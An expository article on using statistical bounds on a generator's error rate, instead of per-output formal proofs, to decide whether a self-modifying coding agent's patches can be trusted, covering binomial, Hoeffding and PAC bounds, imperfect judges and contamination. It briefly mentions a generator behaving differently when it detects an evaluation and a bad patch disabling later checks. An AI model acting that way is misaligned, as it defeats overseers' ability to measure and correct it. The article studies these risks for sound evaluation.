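# Statistical guarantees on a learned generator's error rate as an alternative to formal proof of each output

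## Certifying an output and certifying the generator that produced it

A learned generator is a trained model, today usually a large language model, that produces outputs by sampling, so the same request made twice can return two different programs. People use such models to write code and mathematical proofs, and in some systems the model writes its own code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a kind of agent that uses its coding experience to update "its own assets, architecture, or model parameters" and keeps the updates for later work. A self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own code, prompts, tools or weights and that affects its later behaviour.

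These proposed changes are not good enough to install without review. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes runs in which an agent proposed 2,306 new rules for itself and the software around it rejected 1,062. It rejected 383 of those based on replays of earlier tasks. Of the 383, 211 improved on the failure that had prompted them but made the agent worse at something it was supposed to keep doing well, so a reviewer who looked only at the original failure would have accepted all 211.

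One way to earn trust in a change is to write a specification and have a small trusted program check a proof that the change meets it. Another is to test the generator that produced the change on a sample of tasks, count its mistakes, and infer a limit on how often it errs. Many working systems do neither. For example, the update gate in *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) compares measured risk before and after an update but provides no statistical guarantee. Whether testing can replace proof when a system modifies itself depends first on what each method establishes.

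### A proof before every change

The purest form of the proof route is a theoretical design, the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out in full. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms, which describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever is known about its environment, the rules of probability, and a utility function *u*, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher generates candidate programs together with proofs about them. It may hand control to a candidate only after proving a theorem of this form:

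> *u*(switch to the candidate now) > *u*(do not switch now)

"Do not switch" means continuing to run the present software, including its search for other changes. The candidate must therefore beat everything that search might still find. From this, Schmidhuber derives that any change the machine makes is globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. A relaxed version replaces ">" with "≥", so a change need only be provably no worse.

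Formal proofs can involve probability, as statistical tests do. The Gödel machine's utility is an expected value, and the machine can prove that a change raises expected reward in a random world. It derives the probabilities from axioms, whereas a tester estimates them from counts.

The design's drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, whether because the axioms are too weak or because time runs out. Engineers install unproved changes every day because tests support them, and many of the changes work. This seems to weaken Schmidhuber's defense that humans cannot do much either where no proof of usefulness exists. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews self-improving systems built on language models and finds that their builders have given up proof for statistical approximations or plain benchmark scores.

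Some more modest designs still require proof. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, splits a self-modifying system into a substrate (the thing that changes), a proposer, which may be a language model, and a gate, which is the only part anyone needs to trust. In the demonstration, the substrate is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, and the gate is the proof checker of the Lean language. Every change must come with a proof that it extends the existing behaviour without disturbing it. The gate accepts a change that lets a number act as a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a wrapper that would double every numeric result, because no such proof exists. This requires far less than Schmidhuber's theorem does, since the proof only has to show that the change preserves existing behaviour, and the change's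 usefulness is left to the proposer.

### Two claims about a patch

One example is a coding model that proposes patches to its own agent software. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents such an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the software around it, including prompts, memory, tools and control logic, all stored in a source-code repository. The parameters stay fixed while Σ changes. Given a task, such as a bug report or the log of a failed run, the model writes a patch to Σ. In this example, the developers have the model write one patch for each of 1,000 held-out tasks, which were not used to train or choose it, and someone judges each patch right or wrong.

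Now suppose that one patch rewrites the code that handles requests to open files, and that the specification forbids opening anything outside the project directory. A per-output proof would establish:

> For every request *x*, the patched code, given *x*, meets the specification.

The held-out test aims at a different claim:

> For a task drawn from the distribution *D* and a patch sampled from the generator, Pr[the patch is wrong] ≤ ε.

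"Input" has two meanings here. In the proof, the inputs are the requests that the finished patch will handle, including any that an attacker might pick. In the error rate, the inputs are the tasks given to the model that writes the patches, and the rate is an average over those tasks. A generator with an error rate of 1% could therefore fail every task of some rare kind, as long as that kind makes up less than 1% of *D*.

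*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap with a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score doesn't guarantee that 42 is correct. If his question resembles the benchmark questions and he knows nothing else about it, he can reasonably assume a 90% chance that the answer is right. He would assume the same chance for any answer the model gave him, because the estimate isn't based on examining the answer itself.

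The developers also never see the true error rate. They see 1,000 judged patches, and a lucky draw of tasks can make a bad generator look good. So the full claim has a second probability wrapped around the first:

> Pr[the true error rate is at most ε] ≥ 1 − δ, over the random choice of test tasks and sampled patches,

where ε is a number that the developers compute from the results. Definitions of "probably approximately correct" learning nest the two in the same way, as in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). ε limits errors on new tasks, and δ limits bad luck in the test. With δ at 5%, the procedure yields a false bound in at most one test out of twenty, and on those occasions the true error rate could be anything above ε. The chance that the next patch fails is another matter, and δ is not it.

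Passing more tests cannot turn a claim about the average case into a claim about every case. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) classifies "No input breaks this program" as a Π₁ statement, a claim that every case passes some finite check. One bad input refutes it, but no finite list of good ones proves it. Kang and Kim also prove that a cleverer source of test cases does not remove this limit, because any search that stops after a computable budget will miss the breaking input for infinitely many programs. The exception is a problem with a known bound on how far the search must go. If a program accepts only a few hundred inputs, for example, checking them all amounts to a proof. An error-rate bound is not subject to this limit because it does not claim that every case passes.

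Proof-based guarantees can also be probabilistic. Amit and colleagues work with interactive proofs, in which a checking program queries the model and may accept a wrong answer with some small probability *s*. That limit holds for every question and every wrong answer, even if the questions are chosen to be difficult, because the randomness lies in the exchange between checker and model. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who checks one of a conference schedule's *J* requirements, picked uniformly at random. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*, however the model produced the schedule. A guarantee with a probability below one may therefore still cover each output separately, depending on what the probability is taken over.

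### The patch, the generator and the patched agent

The proof about file requests covers one patch, but not the same model's next patch. The held-out test measures the generator, so it leaves any given patch in roughly the same position as Bob's 42. Neither covers the patched agent, which is what users will deal with. For example, each of the 211 rejected rules repaired its own failure but damaged the agent that carried it. An agent can also do its present work well and still be poor at writing later changes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that in an earlier system, the Huxley Gödel Machine, an agent's benchmark performance did not always match its potential for further self-improvement.

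In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical certificate and draw a similar distinction for trained models. Fresh test examples can certify one frozen model but not the training procedure that made it, because a single observation of the procedure is an entire training run.

In the running example, an output can change the generator, because Σ is part of the generator. The prompts and tools in the repository shape the patches that the model writes, so installing a patch replaces the generator (θ, Σ₀) with (θ, Σ₁). All 1,000 judgements were about (θ, Σ₀), and the unchanged weights give little assurance that the new generator has the same error rate.

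The Gödel machine avoids this problem, at least in theory. Its theorem compares whole futures, so a proof that one change is useful already accounts for that change's effect on every later one. An ordinary specification for a file handler doesn't cover those effects. Proving something about the successor's behavior is harder, because its author can't list in advance what it will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* therefore allows a successor's actions to appear only inside quantifiers, in statements of the form "whatever it does, it will have done so under such-and-such conditions". Making such reasoning reliable was itself a research problem in 2015, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* announced a paper on it by the institute's Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. The proofs that people can now attach to patches also don't cover the agent as a whole.

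### The error judge

Measuring an error rate requires a way to decide which outputs are errors. This error judge may be a formal check, a test suite, a person, or later events. One objection is that if a program can mark the 1,000 test patches, it could be run on every patch, making the error rate unnecessary.

Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* shows how strong the objection is. A compiler translates source code into machine code. One way to trust the result is to prove the compiler correct for all source programs. Another is to leave the compiler unchanged and add a validator that checks each translation. The combined program releases the code if it passes the check and otherwise reports an error. If the validator is proved sound, this combination counts as a verified compiler, even without any proof about the original compiler.

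The same argument applies if a language model replaces the compiler. The wrapper never releases a wrong output, however often the model errs. Statistics can still measure how often the wrapper returns no output, but Leroy treats that as a question of quality and leaves it to ordinary testing. So when a sound check exists and takes little compute, a bound on the unchecked generator's error rate is a poor substitute for running the check.

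Most checks are not sound, and *Odds Law* (2026) calculates how much an imperfect one helps. If a judge accepts correct outputs with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, and its errors are independent of the generator's given correctness, then acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by β/α. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 99% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones. Acceptance raises the odds from 9 to about 178, so roughly one accepted patch in 180 is wrong. The same judge can't find those patches because it has already accepted them, but a better judge that needs more resources could find the ones in a sample. The statistical approach is probably best suited to this arrangement, with a light check on every output and a more intensive one on a few hundred.

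Industry adopted the same arrangement long ago. The American military tested bullets by sampling in the Second World War, since testing every bullet would have left none to ship, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* in the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. NIST recommends sampling when a test is destructive, very costly or too slow. Testing a patch rarely destroys it, but judging it may take an engineer an afternoon, or months of use before a regression shows. Sometimes nobody can write the specification that a proof would need. "This patch makes the agent more useful" is a claim about the world, and Kang and Kim argue that no derivation from mathematics alone can settle whether such a claim is right.

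The practical argument for sampling is weaker for self-modification than for bullets, though. A held-out test of 1,000 patches takes 1,000 laborious judgements, and the same effort would cover the first 1,000 real patches directly, with no need for statistical inference. Sampling saves work only if the developers then rely on one test for many more patches than that. By then the agent may have rewritten much of the software that the test was about, whereas making bullets doesn't change the factory.

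A second language model can judge every output at low cost and without a formal specification, but its mistakes may not be independent of the generator's. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* describes this failure mode, in which learned evaluators can introduce dependencies that invalidate a certificate, so that a system appears certified while it violates its constraints. Human judges also err, so Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's guarantees need a separate bound on how often the person carries out a check incorrectly.

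### From 1,000 patches to the next one

Even if the judge is good and the arithmetic is right, the developers still need four assumptions before the result can support letting the agent install its own patches.

- The 1,000 tasks are representative of those the agent will meet in use. Last spring's bug reports may be a poor guide to this autumn's.
- The generator that writes the next patch is the one the developers tested. Strictly, a single installed patch breaks this. It may upset the previous assumption as well, since, as *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out, a deployed edit changes the distribution in which it is judged.
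- Nothing about the generator is a response to the test. If the developers picked this model out of fifty because it did best on these very tasks, or if it behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, the measured error rate is not the one they will get.
- The errors that the bound permits are few enough, and mild enough, to live with. At an error rate of 1%, 500 patches bring five wrong ones on average, and one of the five could disable the check on all the patches after it.

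## Bounding an error rate with held-out tests

Suppose for now that those four assumptions hold and the error judge makes no mistakes. The developers have drawn *n* = 1,000 tasks independently from *D*, sampled one patch for each, and counted *k* wrong patches. They can compute ε from *n*, *k* and their chosen δ.

### From a count to a bound

Every trial uses a new task and a new patch, so each patch has the same unknown probability *p* of being wrong, and *p* is the true error rate. The trials work like flips of a biased coin. The number of errors therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of getting *k* errors or fewer is

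> B(k, n, p) = the sum, for j from 0 to k, of C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* patches out of *n*.

This probability shrinks as *p* grows. At an error rate of 5%, for example, 1,000 patches would contain 50 errors on average, and five or fewer would be wildly improbable. The developers can therefore reject every value of *p* under which a count as low as theirs has a probability below δ. The largest value left is their bound:

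> ε = the largest p for which B(k, n, p) ≥ δ

Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, explains why it works. Whatever the true error rate is, the bound is false only if the error count falls in the lowest part of the distribution, which has a total probability below δ. Langford writes about classifiers, but the argument also applies to a code generator because it needs only a right-or-wrong result from each trial. It holds for every distribution *D*, but it assumes that the examples are independent draws from *D*, the only assumption Langford calls unverifiable.

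If the test turns up no errors, the formula becomes very simple. The probability of a clean run is (1 − p)^n, and setting that equal to δ gives

> ε = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With 1,000 patches and 95% confidence, ε is 0.30%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so ε is approximately 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. By the same rule, a bound of 1% takes about 300 error-free trials. Very rare failures need far larger tests, which are covered in a later section. A generator that makes mistakes can still pass every trial. One with a true error rate of 0.3% has a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 1,000 tasks without an error.

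### Why the exact bound is tighter near zero

Learning theory often uses a simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a fixed margin to the observed rate:

> ε = k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 1,000 patches at 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. The two methods give these bounds:

| Errors in 1,000 | Observed rate | Exact bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 3.9% |
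| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.69% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 11.7% | 13.9% |

Both columns are valid, but the Hoeffding column is almost useless when the observed error rate is near zero. After a test run with no errors, it still allows an error rate of 3.8%, even though a generator with that error rate would have less than a 1 in 10^16 chance of producing such a run.

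The reason is that the standard deviation of the observed rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), depends on the true error rate *p*. In a test of 1,000, it is 1.6 percentage points if the generator is wrong half the time, but only 0.22 points if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. Hoeffding's margin is the same for every *p*, so it has to be wide enough for the generator that is wrong half the time. The exact method uses the much smaller spread near zero. Hoeffding's bound becomes looser relative to the exact one as tests grow, because its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the zero-error bound in proportion to 1/*n*. The exact method gives a bound of 0.30% after 1,000 error-free trials, while the developers would need about 166,000 to get the same bound from Hoeffding's inequality.

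The error bars that evaluators usually report have the opposite fault. They rely on the central limit theorem to approximate the distribution of the observed rate as a bell curve, whose width is estimated from the data. If a test finds no errors, the estimated width is zero, and the error bar implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for computing error bars, the literature has largely reported scores without them.

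Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. This advice is sensible for estimating a model's accuracy, but less so for a guarantee. After 1,000 tests without an error, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.27%. A generator with a true error rate of 0.28% has a 6% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so at that rate the bound is false more often than the stated 5%. The excess is small, but the exact method avoids it.

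### Related tasks and repeated samples

Test cases can easily fail to be independent. A thousand bug reports may describe only 100 underlying bugs, with ten reports for each. If the model misdiagnoses a bug, it will probably get several of the ten patches wrong, and ten correct patches for the same bug are little more evidence than one.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where *m* is the average size of a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 patches carry about as much information as 182 independent ones. A run with no errors would then support a bound of roughly 1.6%, over five times the original figure.

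Real benchmarks can be worse than this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Effective sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the standard error, so those questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was just 1.10. The developers can't know in advance how large the ratio will be on their own test.

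A clean test run provides no estimate of ρ either. If every patch is correct, the results don't vary, and Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero with or without the correction. The safe approach is to count each bug as one trial. If the 100 bugs are independent draws and all ten patches for each one are correct, the zero-error formula with *n* = 100 gives a bound of 2.95%, whatever the correlation is.

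Sampling many patches from one prompt causes the same problem in a purer form. Suppose the developers sample *K* answers to each of *n* questions. Miller splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

> variance = (variation between questions + variation within a question / K) / n

Drawing more samples per question reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, going from one sample to two cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds. So 1,000 patches for one bug report can show how reliably the model fixes that bug, but they count as only one observation of how well it handles different bug reports.

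Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are, to make the test less noisy, because doing so changes the generator. In one of his worked cases, a model that is right two-thirds of the time at its normal setting scores three-quarters at temperature zero. A bound measured at temperature zero would not apply to the model at its normal setting. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware and the surrounding environment as sources of randomness, so the test should run on the same set-up as the deployed agent.

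### One correct answer and sixteen in a row

Even a good estimate of *p* is easy to misread. It is the chance of an error on a single task, but a user who sees a score of 97% may expect the model to do the tasks reliably. To measure this difference, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four, made up of an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The researchers used those answers to calculate both single-try accuracy and the probability of getting 16 correct answers in a row, four for each question in a family.

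| Model | Single-try accuracy | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top two-thirds of the models could produce at least one right answer in 16 tries for at least 99% of the families, but they were not consistently right.

Some of the drop comes from having 16 chances to fail instead of one, but the scores fell less than they would have if errors were independent. If Claude Opus 5.5 failed at random on 8.8% of tries, it would get through 16 in a row only 23% of the time. The measured figure is 63%. Its failures cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. For an agent that writes patches, this means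 that trying again would help with only some failures. It also means that a single-try score alone isn't enough to calculate the chance of a long run of successes.

Among the top 12 models, the correlation within a family of variants of the same question was only 0.09 to 0.20, lower than one might expect. If the developers' 1,000 tasks came in families of four with that correlation, the test would be equivalent to between 625 and 787 independent tasks, a much smaller loss than on DROP.

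These scores don't estimate everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only easy questions that at least one model from an earlier panel had got wrong. However, most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, and the gap between the two columns doesn't depend on the questions being typical.

### Judges that make mistakes

So far the judge has been perfect. Now let it catch a share *c* of the wrong patches and raise a false alarm on a share *f* of the correct ones. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the resulting relation between the judged and true rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit:

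> judged error rate = f + (c − f) · p

Suppose the judge misses 20% of errors and never raises a false alarm. Then *c* is 0.8, *f* is 0, and the judged rate is 0.8*p*. The binomial calculation bounds the judged rate, so the developers have to divide the result by 0.8 to bound *p*. The bound rises from 0.30% to 0.37% for a clean run, and from 1.05% to 1.31% for a run with five flagged patches. A judge that missed 90% of errors would raise the clean-run bound to 3.0%.

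A miss rate of 20% is therefore not much of a problem if it is known, but developers have to estimate it. Suppose they test the judge on 50 patches that people know to be wrong, and it catches 40. The miss rate in that sample is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 34%. If the developers split their 5% chance of a false bound equally between the two estimates, the clean-run bound rises to about 0.56%.

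It is also hard to get 50 wrong patches from a good generator. At an error rate of 0.3%, people would have to check nearly 17,000 patches to find them. The developers could plant bugs instead, but planted bugs may be easier to spot than the ones the model makes. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether language models recommended items that were really in a catalogue. With only three labelled examples of items that weren't in its film catalogue, correcting for the judge's errors produced negative rates in three cases out of four. The judge was also wrong on 2.3% of the film items but 21.8% of the Amazon products, so a miss rate measured on one kind of patch may not hold for another.

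False alarms raise the judged error rate. If the true error rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 1% of correct patches, the judged rate is about 1.1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same pattern in content moderation, where false alarms dominate the error in measuring rare violations. A bound computed from such a count is too high, which at least errs on the safe side. The developers could subtract the false alarms, but they would need to know the false-alarm rate *f* very precisely. Even with 1,000 correct patches checked by hand, an estimated rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, as large as the bound they hoped for.

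Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compare using human labels to measure a model judge's accuracy with using them to judge the generator's outputs directly. They assume that the model judge can mark an unlimited number of outputs for free. The judge helps most when the generator is right about half the time. By their formula, if the generator is right 99% of the time, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be right more than 99% of the time to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to do so. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that judges remain inaccurate even after developers tune their prompts or train them to match human labels. So for the very low error rates that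 matter in self-modification, a cheap model judge doesn't save much human work.

To support an upper bound on the error rate, an audit of a judge needs to cover the answers the judge passed, because any wrong answers among them go uncounted. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers and had a second one review those that the first had failed. The second disputed only 3% of those verdicts, which suggests that the judge rarely failed correct answers. But the review left out the answers that had passed, so it couldn't show how many errors the judge had missed.

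### Test tasks in the training data

If a bug report and its fix were in a model's training data, a correct patch may show only that the model memorized the fix. Old bug reports from public repositories carry this risk. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 tasks have leaked into the training data and that the model gets all of them right from memory. A run with no errors then contains only 700 informative trials, and the bound on the error rate for new tasks is 0.43%. If 900 have leaked, the bound is 2.95%.

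Developers usually don't know how many tasks have leaked, so they can't apply this correction. They can instead write new tasks after the model's training has ended, or keep the tasks private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and held back the other 432. Secrecy doesn't help if the developers repeatedly use the same tasks to choose between versions, a problem that a later section covers.

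### Estimates without a judge

With code, it is possible to learn something about the error rate with no judge at all. If two programs for the same task give different outputs on the same input, at least one of them is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a measurement. They define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two independently sampled programs disagree on a randomly chosen input. Its error is the probability that one sampled program gives the wrong output on such an input. Two programs can disagree only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong, and each of those has the same probability, so

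> incoherence ≤ 2 × error

An incoherence of 10% therefore means an error of at least 5%. The researchers tested 16 language models on two standard sets of short programming tasks. Disagreement among ten sampled programs detected about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors, with no false positives. Ranking the models by incoherence gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

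These results are impressive for a method that needs no specification or human labels, but they give only a lower bound on the error, and trusting a generator requires an upper bound. Suppose the model writes code to keep requests inside the project directory, and the code never checks for symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Every version follows a link out of the directory, so all the versions agree. On the inputs an attacker would use, the incoherence is zero and the error is 100%. Running more comparisons doesn't help. By the same zero-error formula as before, 1,000 independent comparisons without a disagreement show that the incoherence is at most 0.30%, but they don't give an upper bound on the error.

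The absence of false alarms also depends on each task having exactly one correct output for every input. This assumption suits short exercises better than patches to an agent. Two good patches may word an error message differently or return search results in a different order, and the comparison would count that as a disagreement. Where the assumption holds, disagreement is a good reason to reject a patch or send it to a person. Agreement is a much weaker reason to install one, because a model that makes the same mistake every time will produce patches that agree.

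## PAC bounds computed from training data

Developers can't use the tasks they hold out for testing to improve the generator. With 1,000 judged tasks, they might prefer to tune on all of them and then compute a guarantee from the same results. The binomial bound isn't valid in that case, because it assumes that they fixed the generator before drawing the tasks, and they chose the tuned one because it did well on those tasks. The theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning accounts for this choice by adding a term that loosens the bound.

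### The cost of choosing

Suppose the developers try 50 prompts on all 1,000 tasks and keep one that makes no mistakes, and that every prompt has a true error rate of 0.4%. Each prompt has a 1.8% chance of making no mistakes, but if the prompts fail independently, there is a 60% chance that at least one of the 50 makes none. The developers would keep that prompt and, using the formula for an error-free held-out test, wrongly conclude that its error rate is at most 0.30%.

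A valid bound has to hold for all 50 prompts at once, because any of them might have come out on top. Call the set of candidates the class *H*, and its size |H|. A candidate with a true error rate above ε has a clean run with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). The probability that any such candidate has one is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, |H| · e^(−εn), even if the candidates tend to fail together. Setting this equal to δ gives

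> ε = ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / n

With 50 prompts, 1,000 tasks and 95% confidence, ε is 0.69%. With a million prompts it is only 1.7%, because the cost grows with the logarithm of the class. If the chosen candidate makes some mistakes, the same argument works with Hoeffding's inequality:

> true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

A class of models is PAC-learnable if some learning method has a sample size, depending only on ε and δ, that is sufficient for every data distribution. Given that many independent examples, the method must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose error is within ε of the best in the class. Every finite class is PAC-learnable, but the sample size may be too large to be practical.

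### Vacuous bounds and short descriptions

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they have 2^1,984,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 1.4 billion. If the setting that training picks makes no mistakes on 1,000 tasks, the first formula gives a bound of about 1.4 million. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is true but uninformative, which is usually called "vacuous". A bound below 1 would require more than about 1.4 billion error-free tasks.

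The count treats every setting of the weights as equally likely to be chosen. The developers can instead assign each model *h* a probability P(h), called the prior, before they see the data, and allow that model a share δ · P(h) of the total chance of failure. The shares add up to δ, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H| in the bounds, so the penalty is smaller for models with a higher prior probability.

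Compression provides a natural prior. If a model's file compresses to *C* bits under a scheme fixed in advance, the prior can give it a probability of roughly 2^(−C), which makes the penalty

> √( (C · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

plus a small allowance for recording the length of the file. What matters is the length of the shortest available description, however many parameters the model has.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a learner that ends up with a probability distribution *Q* over models. The penalty then depends on KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *Q* has moved from the prior *P*. A common form is

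> true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / 2n )

If *Q* puts all its weight on one model, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) again.

### From GPT-2 to LLaMA2

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024), first released as a preprint in 2023, gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. It bounds the loss on the next token, the word or word fragment that the model predicts. The loss is measured in bits, and guessing at random among GPT-2's tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. The formula for the bound works only if the loss has an upper limit, but this loss has none, since a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. The researchers therefore mixed a little random guessing into the model's predictions to limit the loss.

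The bound also required a very compressible model. The method, SubLoRA, starts from random weights that a short seed can reproduce and trains only a small set of numbers that determine the changes to those weights. For a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, this gave a bound of 12.12 bits, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 4,500 equally likely tokens. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, against 4.35 for an ordinary version of the same model. The ordinary version's bound was a vacuous 70.76 bits.

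Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained bounds for models that write grammatically by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the proof uses an inequality for sequences in which each prediction is conditional on what came before. The Amber dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, and dividing by such a large *n* allows much longer model descriptions. The researchers could compute bounds for published LLaMA2 models whose weights had been rounded to two bits each, without retraining them.

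| Model | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, SubLoRA | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2 small, ordinary | 70.76 | 15.62 | 100% |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2-bit | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2-bit | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

Top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is wrong. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model has a worse bound than the 7-billion-parameter one because its compressed form is longer. At two bits per weight, the compression formula gives a penalty of about 20 percentage points for the larger model and 6 for the smaller. Reducing the smaller model's penalty to 0.3 points would take over 500 trillion training tokens.

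### Why a token bound is not an error rate for programs

A top-1 error of 47.5% is measured per token, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of the model's programs are wrong. Many token errors are harmless, such as a different variable name or a synonym in a comment, but one wrong token in a 500-token patch can make the patch open a file outside the project directory. There is no general formula for converting a token error rate into a program error rate.

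The token-level bound also averages over contexts from the dataset, with only the next token drawn afresh. Lotfi and colleagues say that it doesn't cover new contexts. A model writing a patch soon reaches contexts outside the dataset, because each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next. The researchers do show that an estimate of the bounded quantity has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes. That is good evidence that the quantity is meaningful, but it doesn't provide a bound on task performance. The chat versions of LLaMA2 had worse bounds than the originals, although their extra training was meant to make them more useful.

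Finally, the guarantee applies only to the compressed model. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that nothing limits how much that model differs from the original, so a tight bound on one may reveal little about the other.

### Newer bounds, and a fresh test for comparison

Than and Phan bound a model's error rate without compressing the model. They divide the space of inputs into 200 regions, chosen without reference to the model or its training data, and count how many training examples fall in each. They applied the method to 30 unmodified image classifiers trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. The bounds ranged from 30% to 56%, while the true error rates appear to be between 12% and 30%, judging by held-out images.

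These bounds are non-vacuous, but they are a poor way to compare models. With the simplest choice of regions, every model's bound is its training error plus the same 36.65 points. The vision transformer ViT-L/16 has a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%. A RegNet model has a higher training error, 5.6%, and therefore a worse bound, but its test error is only 11.8%. At the same 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9 points to the error measured on just 1,000 fresh images. The best choice of regions reduces the addition to 26.5 points, but it uses ImageNet's validation images, which could have been used to test the models directly.

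*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the roughly 10,000 internal features it uses instead of its billions of parameters. It reports a bound of 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. For GPT-2 small, the bound is 14.84 bits with 200,000 calibration examples and a vacuous 20.11 with 32,000. The token-level method had already given a bound of 7.61 bits for a quantized GPT-2 small, although the two set-ups differ.

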